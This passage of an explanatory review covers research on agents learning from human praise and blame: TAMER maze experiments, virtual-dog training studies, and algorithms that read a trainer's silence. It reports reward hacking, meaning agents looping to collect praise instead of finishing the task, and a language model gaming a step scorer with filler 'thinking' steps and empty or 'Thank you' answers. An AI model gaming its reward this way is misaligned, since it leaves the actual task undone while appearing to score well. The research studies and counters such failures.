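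The link between praise and failure also disappeared. At discount factors of 0.9 and below, robots that received relatively more praise did better, and the rank correlation was above 0.59 in each group. At 0.99 and 1, the correlations were positive but not significant. One would expect this pattern if good behaviour earns praise and praise does no harm.

### What a short-sighted agent gives up

Even if a discount factor of 0 works well in both versions, there is a reason to use 0.99. With 0.99, the agent can in principle learn from a single reward at the goal and find its own way there, perhaps by a better route than the trainer knows. With 0, it can't work back from a goal, so the trainer has to indicate which action is right in each place.

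Knox and Stone looked for this advantage in the robots that had learned the continuing maze. They first started each robot from ten squares that were off the shortest route. Of the 19 successful robots with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten. Robots with lower discount factors found it less often, although they may also have had less experience of those squares during training.

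The researchers then blocked the usual route just before the water, so each robot had to take a longer way round without further help from its trainer. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the water within 100 steps. Only one of 14 did at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7.

So the far-sighted robots had often learned something about where the water was, as well as how to get there. But ten of the 19 still failed when the route changed. Many trainers probably just rewarded each correct step, which gives an agent little information about the goal.

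### When the agent plans mainly nearby

VI-TAMER can update every square because the maze has only 30. Most real tasks have too many states for that, so agents usually concentrate on states they can reach soon. Knox and Stone built a version called aVI-TAMER that plans this way. At each step, it simulates many 40-step paths from its current position and updates the values along them. Knox and Stone compared aVI-TAMER with VI-TAMER in the continuing maze, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a longer session of ten trips or 450 steps.

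VI-TAMER completed all ten trips for each of its 22 trainers, while the new version, aVI-TAMER, did so for nine of 19 (p = 0.0001). Half of the VI-TAMER robots had found the water within 70 steps, but the median for aVI-TAMER was 250 steps. aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates per step, typically 589 compared with 4,800 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone doubt this mattered much, because four times as many updates would have extended aVI-TAMER's exhaustive search by less than one step.

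Praise is the suspected reason the robot never finishes the task. Every value starts at 0, and praise raises the values of squares the robot has updated often. Squares it hasn't updated stay at 0, so they look worse. The robot therefore returns to familiar squares and raises their values further. It rarely gets near the water, so the trainer has no chance to praise it for getting there.

Making the task continuing doesn't stop the agent from collecting praise instead of finishing the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 0.5 per step raises every square's true value by 50, but an estimate changes only when the agent updates it. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) notes that, in general, adding a positive constant to the reward is equivalent to starting with lower value estimates. The agent then avoids actions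 it has not tried. A perfect planner would eventually correct all the estimates, but aVI-TAMER does not update many of them.

Another 18 people trained aVI-TAMER in the episodic maze, and it did about as well as in the continuing one. In the episodic maze, robots that received relatively more praise did worse (correlation −0.50, p = 0.035), but there was no significant relationship in the continuing maze. Robots in the episodic maze also seemed more likely to get worse after a perfect trip (seven of nine, compared with four of 11 in the continuing maze), but with groups this small, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Getting worse after a perfect trip would make sense if trainers give more praise when the robot does well, because the extra praise makes looping more attractive.

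For the fifth experiment, Knox and Stone reused the 19 stored Mountain Car models but made the task continuing. The agent again updated only states it visited. It reached the top faster than in the episodic version at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, by about 5 steps per attempt at 0.3 and 153 at 0.99. But its performance still fell steadily as the discount factor rose above 0.7, and was especially poor above 0.9, so far-sighted learning was still not a good choice in this experiment.

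Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, rejected using high initial estimates to draw the agent to unfamiliar squares in complex tasks. A robot that tries everything will do many things its trainer has just punished, and the trainer may conclude that it isn't learning. The reward model also keeps changing during training. If the agent resets its estimates after every change, it loses what it has learned, and if it sets them high only once, the effect soon wears off. In their later article, they were more open to mild optimism, or to starting from an estimate of the average reward.

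A related method subtracts a running average from the reward. *Reward Centering* (2024) found that standard algorithms for continuing tasks did much worse when all rewards shifted by a constant, while the same algorithms with centred rewards were unaffected. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also found that centring removed the harm from adding a large constant to every reward. Centring looks well suited to a trainer whose rewards are all too high by the same amount. It would be risky in an episodic task, where subtracting a constant changes how much the agent gains by finishing early. It also can't replace negative feedback that a trainer withheld.

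### A pit near the start

In the first five experiments, the task could end only in success. A trainer could exploit this by giving only blame, because the robot would then head for the water to make the blame stop. Knox and Stone didn't want to build that trick into the algorithm, since it works only if every ending is a success.

The last experiment added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. In the episodic version, falling in ended the attempt, so a robot that received only blame would probably learn to jump into the pit. In the continuing version, falling in sent the robot back to the start. All the robots had a discount factor of 0.99. The counts below, worked out from the published tests, are for robots that reached the water at least ten times in 450 steps.

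| | Continuing | Episodic |
|---|---|---|
| VI-TAMER, which plans across the whole maze | 11 of 15 | 0 of 16 |
| aVI-TAMER, which plans mainly nearby | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

VI-TAMER did much better when the task was continuing rather than episodic (p < 0.0001). The smaller difference for aVI-TAMER could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). In the episodic maze, VI-TAMER agents that received more praise tended to succeed less, but the correlation of −0.43 was only marginally significant (p = 0.099). The other three groups showed no significant correlation.

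In the episodic maze, the weaker planner, aVI-TAMER, did better than the stronger one (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone think it was less likely to find the positive circuits. Improving an agent's planner without fixing a bad objective may therefore make its behaviour worse.

They advise using short-sighted learning in practical systems for now and developing far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research aim. That seems right when a trainer can easily judge each step. It is less helpful when the trainer knows what the agent should achieve but can't tell which step is best.

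### The same loop in learning from comparisons

An agent can learn to put off finishing its task even if nobody praises it too much. In many newer systems, a person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the system learns a score for each step that explains the person's choices. In the usual model, the choice depends on the difference between the clips' total scores. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every step's score changes both totals equally, so the difference stays the same. The comparisons therefore can't show whether a typical step is worth −0.5 or +0.5, but an agent that maximises its total score may rush to the end if it is −0.5 and loop forever if it is +0.5.

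Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. In 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that added up the learned scores with one that always took the highest-scoring action. The two agents' results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better agent was the one predicted by this rule: the adding agent never finishes if the highest-scoring loop has a positive total, and always finishes if that total is negative. Adding up the scores therefore helped or hurt depending on whether the agent should finish the task.

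To fix this, they include clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step has a reward of 0. Because these rewards are fixed, the system can no longer shift all the scores up or down without changing its predictions. This brought the best score in each state closer to 0, where summing the scores does no harm, but not exactly to 0.

Language models can exploit added-up scores too. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using a second model to score each step of a solution. The scoring model had learned from people's judgements of whether each step was correct. When the training algorithm added the scores up, the language model learned to write preparatory "thinking" steps, which scored well, without solving the problem. Training collapsed at its 25th step, and by the 80th the language model's average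 result on five tests had fallen from 39.5 to about 30.

Cheng and colleagues then valued each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so extra good steps could not make up for a bad one. The average rose to 49.3. But by step 270 the model had found another weakness in the scorer, which gave high marks to empty answers and replies such as "Thank you." Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3.

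## Virtual dogs on a garden path

A parent who gives a toddler candy for using the toilet may hope the child will think, "Using the toilet gets me candy," or, "They gave me candy, so using the toilet must be right." The psychologists Mark Ho, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil and the computer scientist Michael Littman asked which of these lessons people intend when they reward and punish. On the *incentive account*, trainers expect a learner to collect as much reward as it can. On the *communication account*, they expect the learner to treat each reward or punishment as a comment on whether an action was right, and to work out what the trainer wants.

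The two accounts differ over positive circuits, which are loops of actions that earn net praise. These loops ruin feedback that works as incentives, but are harmless if the feedback is a series of comments. The four researchers first looked for them in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*. In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues reanalysed the same data and added several experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

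### Two learners and one loop

The task takes place on a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner, and its house is in the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The trainer has to teach the dog to reach the house without stepping in the garden, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

One kind of learner maximises reward. It values action a in state s at

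Q(s,a) = f₀ + max (γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …)

where f₀ is the feedback for that action, f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for the actions after it, and the maximum is over everything the dog could do next. It takes the action with the highest Q.

The other kind infers the trainer's intention. It considers every policy π* that the trainer might be trying to teach, and updates the probability of each one as feedback comes in:

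P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ P(f | s, a, π*)

P(π*) is the probability the learner gave that policy before training. ∏ multiplies one term for each step so far, and each term measures how well the feedback fits if π* is the target. In the learners that Ho and colleagues built for their later experiments, the term is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matches the target and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it doesn't. Feedback of f therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by e^(2f). At the start, where the dog can only go up or right, praise worth 0.5 for going up raises the probability that up is right from 50 to 73 per cent. A treat worth 1 raises it to 88 per cent, and feedback of 0 changes nothing. This is the label reading of feedback, except that stronger signals count for more.

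The reward-maximising and intent-inferring learners end up doing the same thing if a trainer is teaching a single action, such as pressing a lever. They behave differently when the dog can walk in a circle. Suppose the trainer gives +0.5 for each right step and −0.5 for each wrong one, and the dog gets a treat worth 1 for entering the house. The dog goes up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden, and left onto the starting tile. Leaving the garden counts as right, so the dog has earned four praises and two scoldings, a net gain of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 to the reward-maximising dog and going straight home is worth about 2.5, so it keeps circling. The intent-inferring dog learns from the same feedback that the two steps down were wrong, and goes home.

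A trainer who thinks of praise as an incentive can prevent this by rewarding only the last step, or by punishing wrong steps more heavily. If the incentive account is right, positive circuits should be rare, or should at least disappear once the dog starts to use them.

### Feedback on single steps

In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each watched 24 different dogs take one step. The steps covered every tile and every direction. After each step, the trainer set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (+1).

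Ho and colleagues then added up each trainer's feedback for the six steps of the loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 trainers and averaged +1.20. In the 2019 analysis, they also calculated what a reward-maximising dog would do with each person's feedback. With a discount factor of 0.99, the dog would have ended up in some kind of loop for 38 of the 39 trainers.

Most of the trainers believed that dogs look far enough ahead for the loop to tempt them. When the researchers asked the 39 trainers whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 35 said it would. A dog with that preference must have a discount factor above about 0.79, which is high enough for the loop to matter.

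The loops didn't depend on trainers being generous overall, since the average feedback across all 24 steps was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loop's total feedback is positive because four of its six steps are correct. So a loop with positive total feedback is not in itself evidence of positivity bias, and a designer who removed the bias would still have to deal with loops.

The mixed scale might have confused people, because a shock and a treat look like incentives while scolding and praise look like messages. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 new trainers. Half used a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half used a scale of scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 of 40 trainers created a positive circuit, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

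### Judging the step or judging the ground

Most trainers fell into two groups of about equal size. In the 2015 analysis, each group had 17 people, and five were in neither. The 2019 analysis, which used a different measure of similarity, had groups of 15 and 16, with eight people in neither.

One group judged actions, rewarding steps that took the dog closer to the house along the path and punishing steps that didn't, much as the communication account predicts.

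The other group judged where the dog ended up. They rewarded it for stepping onto the path, even if it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping into the garden. A reward-maximising dog would do even worse with these trainers, since it could walk back and forth on the path and earn praise at every step. Most of these trainers had understood the task, as all but five had mentioned the house when they described, before training, what the dog should learn.

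Neither account had predicted this second group. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the full route for later, or that they expected the dog to be able to tell a path from a garden. Either would be communication, but not a kind that the intent-inferring learner can follow. If a trainer praises "up" and "down" equally strongly on the same tile, that learner cannot tell which one the trainer wants. The experiment is therefore better evidence against the incentive account than for this model of communication. Only one of the 39 trainers gave feedback that would teach a reward-maximiser.

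### One dog that gets better

A trainer who sees 24 dogs for one step each cannot compare a dog's step with its earlier behaviour. In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight "game days". The researchers had fixed the dog's steps in advance, so everyone saw the same behaviour whatever feedback they gave. On the first two days, the dog always chose a wrong step. Its chance of a wrong step was 45 per cent on day 3, 10 per cent on days 4 and 5, and zero on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop. The trainers seem to have believed in the dog's progress, because none rated it "not responsive at all".

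On the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave net reward around the loop, with an average of +0.67, about half the average for isolated steps.

The experiment also tested whether trainers can judge an agent's current policy by watching it, as policy-dependent feedback requires. At the end of each day, the trainers rated the dog's ability and, from day 2, its improvement since the day before. The 2015 paper reports an average correlation of 0.93 between their ratings of ability and the dog's programmed chance of a right step, and a correlation of 0.85 between their ratings of improvement and the daily changes in that chance.

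The result for ability held up: it was 0.95 when Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and 0.93 in a new group of 41 trainers. The result for improvement did not hold up, at only 0.44 in the reanalysis and 0.49 in the new group. People are apparently good at judging how well an agent performs but only fair at judging how much it has changed. Only the first skill matters for estimating the advantage.

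### Praise that shrinks but doesn't stop

As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, a trainer whose feedback equals the advantage gives less and less praise as the agent improves. On a tile with one right step worth +1 and one wrong step worth −1, ignoring what happens later, a dog that steps wrongly with probability ε averages 1 − 2ε, so the advantage of the right step is 1 − (1 − 2ε) = 2ε. In the experiment, that is 0.9 on day 3 and 0.2 on days 4 and 5, and it would be 0 once the dog is perfect. More generally, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* shows that the advantage always averages zero over the actions an agent takes, so an agent that always does the same thing should get no feedback for it.

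The trainers reduced their praise for correct steps toward the house by only about 0.03 a day. On the last day it was still around 0.65, more than an ordinary "Good dog!"

Two perfect days may not have been enough for trainers to change their standard, so Ho and colleagues gave the new group of 41 a dog that was perfect for seven days in a row before it walked the loop on day 12. Praise for right steps fell a little faster, by about 0.05 a day, and ended at 0.43. The loop now earned an average of +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

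People varied widely around the average. Ho's master's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, which covers many of the same experiments, reports that only 17 of the 41 people significantly reduced their feedback over the perfect days and only three completely stopped rewarding the dog. Twenty-one still gave net reward around the loop.

These results fall between the predictions of two simple models. Praise would not have shrunk if trainers had only labelled steps as right or wrong, and it would have disappeared if they had only compared the dog with its usual behaviour. A slow-moving reference point could produce the same pattern for a while, but it is hard to reconcile with the ratings, which show that trainers knew how good the dog had become and still praised it. It seems more likely that they praised the dog partly for being right and partly for doing better than usual, and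 that only the second kind of praise would go away as the dog improved. However, nobody fitted such a mixture to these data, and it might describe the group without describing any one trainer, since some people cut their praise and others didn't.

Praise may also shrink for reasons unrelated to a standard. In the 2015 paper, the researchers suggest that some trainers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards, as they might with a real one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes praise for repeated good behaviour as redundant, which would make it less worth giving even if the trainer's opinion of the behaviour hadn't changed. But the procedure may have kept praise going, because trainers had to submit a response after every step and might have felt rude leaving the slider at "doing nothing".

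### Dogs that learn from the feedback

In the third set of experiments, trainers taught virtual dogs controlled by real learning algorithms, whereas the earlier dogs had not learned at all. A trainer who created a positive circuit could now watch the dog exploit it.

Four of the six learners maximised reward. Two of them used Q-learning, as Sophie did, and two planned with a map of the garden. In each pair, one learner started with neutral expectations and the other started out expecting high reward from any step it hadn't tried. The remaining two learners inferred the trainer's intention. One began by treating all 2,592 possible target policies as equally likely, and the other considered only policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

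Before recruiting anyone, Ho and colleagues ran simulated trainers to check that the task was possible. Trainers using an incentive strategy rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps into the garden or back along the path. They succeeded with all six learners, including the two that inferred intentions. Trainers who rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with those two. A human trainer could therefore have taught any of the dogs, and the incentive strategy was safer for someone who didn't know which dog they had.

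Each experiment had 180 human trainers, 30 for each learner, and lasted ten game days of up to ten steps. In the first, the dogs took a random step 20 per cent of the time. In the second, they always took the step they currently estimated to be best. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud on a white carpet.

The results were similar in all three. People taught every kind of learner to keep mostly to the path, but they were significantly better at getting the intent-inferring learners to the end of it. The reward-maximisers tended to stay outside the house, walking in loops that earned them praise.

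For an earlier run with dogs that never took random steps, the thesis reports how many trainers got their dog to take the perfect four-step route on at least one day.

| Learner | Trainers with at least one perfect day |
|---|---|
| Infers intention, all policies equally likely | 31 of 31 |
| Infers intention, assumes good and bad tiles | 26 of 28 |
| Q-learning, neutral start | 26 of 30 |
| Planning, neutral start | 21 of 30 |
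| Planning, optimistic start | 10 of 25 |
| Q-learning, optimistic start | 2 of 30 |

The neutral Q-learner did almost as well as the intent-inferring dogs, mostly because it was bad at maximising reward. It stuck to the first route that earned praise and often didn't discover that a loop would earn more. The optimistic learners tried everything and found the loops. Knox and Stone saw something similar in their maze with a pit, where the weaker planner reached the water more often. One perfect day is also a weak test of success, and it doesn't show that the dog had settled on the right route.

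### Did trainers change their feedback?

If people think of praise as an incentive, they should praise the steps along the way less when they see a dog circling for treats. Ho and colleagues found no sign of this in their 2019 article. Trainers of reward-maximising dogs praised those steps about as much as trainers of intent-inferring dogs did. In the first experiment, the planning dogs, which were best at exploiting loops, received slightly more praise than the Q-learning dogs.

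The thesis reports a different result for the dogs that never took random steps. Several trainers wrote afterwards that they had noticed the dog was seeking rewards and had changed the size of their rewards in response. For trainers who had achieved at least one perfect day, Ho aligned the feedback around the first such day. Those with reward-maximising dogs had reduced their praise for steps along the path until the loop no longer gave a net reward, and the dogs then learned the route.

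This analysis probably exaggerates how often people adapt. It leaves out trainers who never succeeded, and a reward-maximiser that has found a loop will go home only if the loop stops earning it praise, so the successful trainers were bound to include those who had cut their praise. The 2019 comparison could understate how often people adapt, because an average over all the trainers can hide a minority who changed. Together, the two analyses suggest that some people work out what the dog is doing when it takes no random steps, but that most don't, at least within a hundred steps.

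Knox and Stone's maze trainers gave less praise relative to blame at high discount factors, but they may not have adapted much more than Ho and colleagues' trainers. Knox and Stone's measure includes blame for going in circles, whereas Ho and colleagues looked only at praise for right steps. Trainers could easily blame the circling more while praising the right steps as much as ever, and that combination is often too weak to stop the loop.

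### A message or a mistake?

The communication account makes the surplus praise look sensible. If praise means "that step was right", a trainer should give it for every right step, and a dog that walks in circles has misunderstood. But the same feedback could come from a trainer who wants the dog to work for rewards and hasn't noticed the loop. Ho and colleagues themselves mention that positive circuits are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, and an expert who writes a faulty reward function isn't trying to communicate with the program.

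The first experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The trainers knew that a dog would enjoy two scoldings and four praises, but the researchers asked about that sequence after the training and in the abstract. A trainer could answer correctly without realising that their own feedback contained that sequence.

In the thesis's first experiment, experience with dogs or children did not seem to correct the mistake. Dog owners and parents created loops as large as everyone else's, and people with more experience of dogs gave slightly more net reward around the loop. Ho suggests that the habit may be innate. A sample of 39 people, a third of whom owned a dog, is weak evidence for this, and the suggestion assumes that real dogs exploit such loops often enough for their owners to learn from it.

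The experiments with live learners are more informative because the trainers could see that something was wrong and mostly kept giving the same feedback. We would expect this of people who are trying to communicate and repeat themselves when the listener doesn't respond. But it is easier to notice that a dog is circling than to work out why, and the trainers who did work it out changed their feedback. They may have been correcting an error, or they may have realised that this dog didn't treat feedback as comments on its behaviour and switched to incentives.

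There is also a theoretical case for communication. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that incentives are an inefficient way to teach a sequence of actions, because the trainer has to block every positive circuit. Behavior learned through incentives should also fade when the trainer leaves, whereas a toddler whose mother has encouraged her to open a box may keep trying after the mother has gone. This explains why communication would be a good strategy, but it isn't evidence that a given trainer was using it.

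Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. If punishment worked only as an incentive, a harmless one should have little effect.

On balance, the experiments show that most people don't design their feedback as a system of incentives. They are weaker evidence that people consciously mean it as communication. Whether they do may not matter much to a designer, because the agent shouldn't add up the praise in either case.

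The difference does matter when trainers praise wrong steps. A trainer who uses praise to communicate can reasonably say "Good dog!" after every right step, however often. It is harder to justify rewarding a dog for walking away from the house, as the trainers who judged the ground the dog walked on did, unless the trainer is teaching a simpler lesson first. A learner that infers the trainer's intent treats that praise as evidence that the step was right, and so becomes more confident in a wrong step.

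The simple communication model also can't represent a moving standard, because its feedback depends only on whether the action was right. Ho and colleagues suggest adding the trainer's opinion of the learner to the model. They cite work by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how people interpret praise and criticism. People who believe a teacher doesn't know their ability take praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. This can reverse when they believe the teacher does know it, so that praise suggests low expectations and criticism suggests high ones. A learner that made the same inference would need to estimate its trainer's expectations before it could interpret "Good dog!"

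## Trainers who say nothing

The trainers in the garden experiments had to submit a response after every step. Most people who teach an agent are free to say nothing, and what their silence means depends on their habits. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. If a trainer only scolds, a dog that hears nothing is probably doing fine.

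*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presented two algorithms that can learn from a trainer's silence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reported further studies of when people praise, blame or do neither.

### Four training strategies

Participants taught a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds, a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session when they thought the dog had learned enough or never would. The dog's move had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so the dog had no loops to exploit.

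Loftin and colleagues sorted the sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's correct moves and whether the trainer responded to more than half of its wrong ones.

| Strategy | Usually responds to correct moves | Usually responds to wrong moves | Volunteers' sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 | 59 |
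| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | No | No | 3 | 10 |

The volunteers' column counts sessions from 105 people, some of whom trained several dogs. The last column combines three studies in which the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. It leaves out sessions where the agent learned less than half of the task.

The ratio of praise to blame rises when the agent behaves well. These counts avoid that problem because the researchers knew the right direction for every rat and could measure responses to correct and wrong moves separately. In both groups, trainers who favoured one kind of response nearly always favoured praise, and the agent's good behaviour can't explain that.

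The proportion of trainers who withhold blame depends on who the trainers are. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training communities, including a Facebook group about positive reinforcement. In the first of the two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if their agent got 90 per cent of the task right, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything.

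The agent's appearance made no significant difference. In two other groups, the dog cried out when the trainer punished it, and 24 per cent of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10 to 14 per cent for a dog that didn't cry. These differences were not significant either, though sympathy could explain them.

Most trainers kept to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, 85 per cent of sessions had the same strategy in both halves. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, in 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused. Loftin, Peng and colleagues report in *Learning Something from Nothing* that this change often accompanied an improvement in the dog's performance. One trainer said they had allowed mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, and punished them once it had "learned" the right answer. Another ignored mistakes throughout, but started to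 reward correct moves only at random as the dog got better.

### How silence becomes evidence

SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) models the trainer's response in two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action matches the policy they want to teach, and is wrong with probability ε. Then they decide whether to respond. If they think the action is correct, they withhold praise with probability μ⁺, and if they think it is wrong, they withhold blame with probability μ⁻. This gives the following probabilities:

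| Response | After a correct action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Blame | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

A reward-focused trainer might misjudge 10 per cent of actions, withhold praise 10 per cent of the time and withhold blame 90 per cent of the time. The probability of silence would then be 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after a correct action, and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore evidence that the action was wrong, because it is about 4.6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one (0.82 / 0.18).

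Suppose a rat appears at the top of the screen for the first time, the dog runs left, and this trainer does nothing. SABL starts by giving each direction a 25 per cent chance of being right. It multiplies the probability of left by 0.18 and the other three by 0.82, then rescales them to add up to 100 per cent. Left falls to 7 per cent and the others rise to 31 per cent each, so the dog will try another direction next time. A scolding would have been only slightly more informative, lowering left to about 4 per cent.

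If the trainer mainly punishes, silence instead suggests that the action was correct. With μ⁺ at 0.9 and μ⁻ at 0.1, the probability of silence is 0.82 after a correct action and 0.18 after a wrong one, so silence raises the probability that left is correct to 60 per cent. If the trainer withholds praise and blame equally often, silence is equally likely after either action and provides no evidence.

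The evidence from praise and blame doesn't depend on the trainer's strategy in this way. With an error rate of 10 per cent, praise is 9 to 1 evidence that the action was correct, however rarely the trainer gives it. Actual error rates may be lower. Loftin and colleagues estimated 8.5 per cent for the volunteers and 3.4 per cent for one Mechanical Turk group. They could only count errors in praise and blame, since nobody can tell whether a silent trainer has misjudged the action.

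### Learning the trainer's strategy

SABL needs μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates them during training. Once praise and blame have made the right direction clear for some of the rats, the trainer's silences about those rats show whether the trainer tends to ignore correct moves or wrong ones. I-SABL can then use that tendency to interpret silence about the other rats.

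I-SABL starts with a random guess at the policy the trainer wants. It calculates how well each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ would explain the session so far if that guess were right. Then it scores every action in every situation:

score = α × (praises − blames) + β × silences

The highest-scoring actions become the new guess, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. The weight α depends on the error rate. The weight β is the evidence from one silence, averaged over the possible strategies, with those that fit the session well counting more. β is negative if the trainer seems reward-focused and positive if they seem punishment-focused.

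If I-SABL assigned probability 1 to the reward-focused trainer from the example, α would be ln 9, about 2.2, and β would be ln(0.18 / 0.82), about −1.5. An action that had earned one praise and two silences would score −0.8, lower than an action the dog had never tried.

### Tests against learners that ignore silence

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated praise as +1 and blame as −1 and chose the action with the highest average. One ignored silences, as the original TAMER does, and the other counted them as 0. SABL learned the right direction for all 12 rat positions in 53 per cent of sessions, while the other two did so in 17 and 19 per cent.

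This result provides little evidence about silence, because Loftin and colleagues set both of SABL's silence probabilities to 0.1, which made SABL ignore silence too. SABL's advantage may have come from treating feedback as labels. It also used only the trainer's last response to each move, so people could correct a mistake, while the other learners added up repeated presses.

The second study is a better test because it compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. In this study, 26 people trained at least one dog to the end. I-SABL learned all 12 directions in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for SABL (p < 0.01). The two learned at similar speeds until they had three-quarters of the directions right, as one would expect if I-SABL first has to learn what the trainer's silence means. But trainers began 62 of the 83 sessions with a reward-focused strategy, which suits I-SABL,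 so the benefit would probably be smaller for people like the Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly responded to everything.

Loftin and colleagues also ran simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible target policies. The table gives the average number of steps each learner needed to identify the right one.

| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
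|---|---|---|---|
| SABL, told the correct strategy | 47 | 65 | 51 |
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, ignoring silence | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, told the opposite strategy | – | Usually failed | Usually failed |

The simulated trainers behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these figures are a best case. They still show that a designer who doesn't know the trainer's strategy should ignore silence or infer its meaning, because assuming the wrong meaning can keep the agent from learning anything.

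### Policy shaping and its human teachers

Advise, the label-reading algorithm by Griffith and colleagues, handles praise and blame as SABL does, with its consistency C equal to 1 − ε. It learns nothing about the trainer's wishes from silence, but the agent also learns from a programmed reward. The agent multiplies the probability that each action is best according to the feedback by the probability that it is best according to its own experience, a method Griffith and colleagues call policy shaping. If the probabilities for left and right are 0.6 and 0.4 from experience, and 0.2 and 0.8 from feedback, the products are 0.12 for left and 0.32 for right, so the agent goes right 73 per cent of the time.

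Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with a simulated trainer. With correct feedback on every move in a small Pac-Man game, Advise scored 0.77 on their scale of improvement over an unaided learner, and the best rival method scored 0.58. When the trainer responded to half of the moves and was right 80 per cent of the time, Advise fell behind that rival in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25) but stayed ahead in a second game, Frogger (0.22 against 0.09).

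The designer has to choose C, the trainer's assumed consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes a version that estimates C for each trainer. With eight simulated trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, estimating C worked better than assuming 0.8 for everyone. With the correct value of C, the learner can get as much information from a trainer who is always wrong as from one who is always right.

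In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried the method with 26 people. Each watched videos of Pac-Man, which paused after every move, and pressed "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. On average they stayed silent 30 per cent of the time. In the first round, they had no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone then judged the same moves again, mirrored so that they wouldn't recognise the videos.

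The table shows the average score of an agent that used each set of feedback while learning over 1,000 games.

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

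People did better than the simulated trainer, which judged moves against one way to win and often punished moves that belonged to another. Telling people that silence meant "no mistake" removed most of their advantage. Those instructions also told them to give praise ("c") only for moves they were sure were the best, so the agent probably got much less praise for reasonable moves.

Cederborg and colleagues then took the feedback that people had given without instructions and changed how the agent interpreted silence. The agent learned faster when it treated silence as approval. This worked better even for teachers who had been told that silence meant "could do better".

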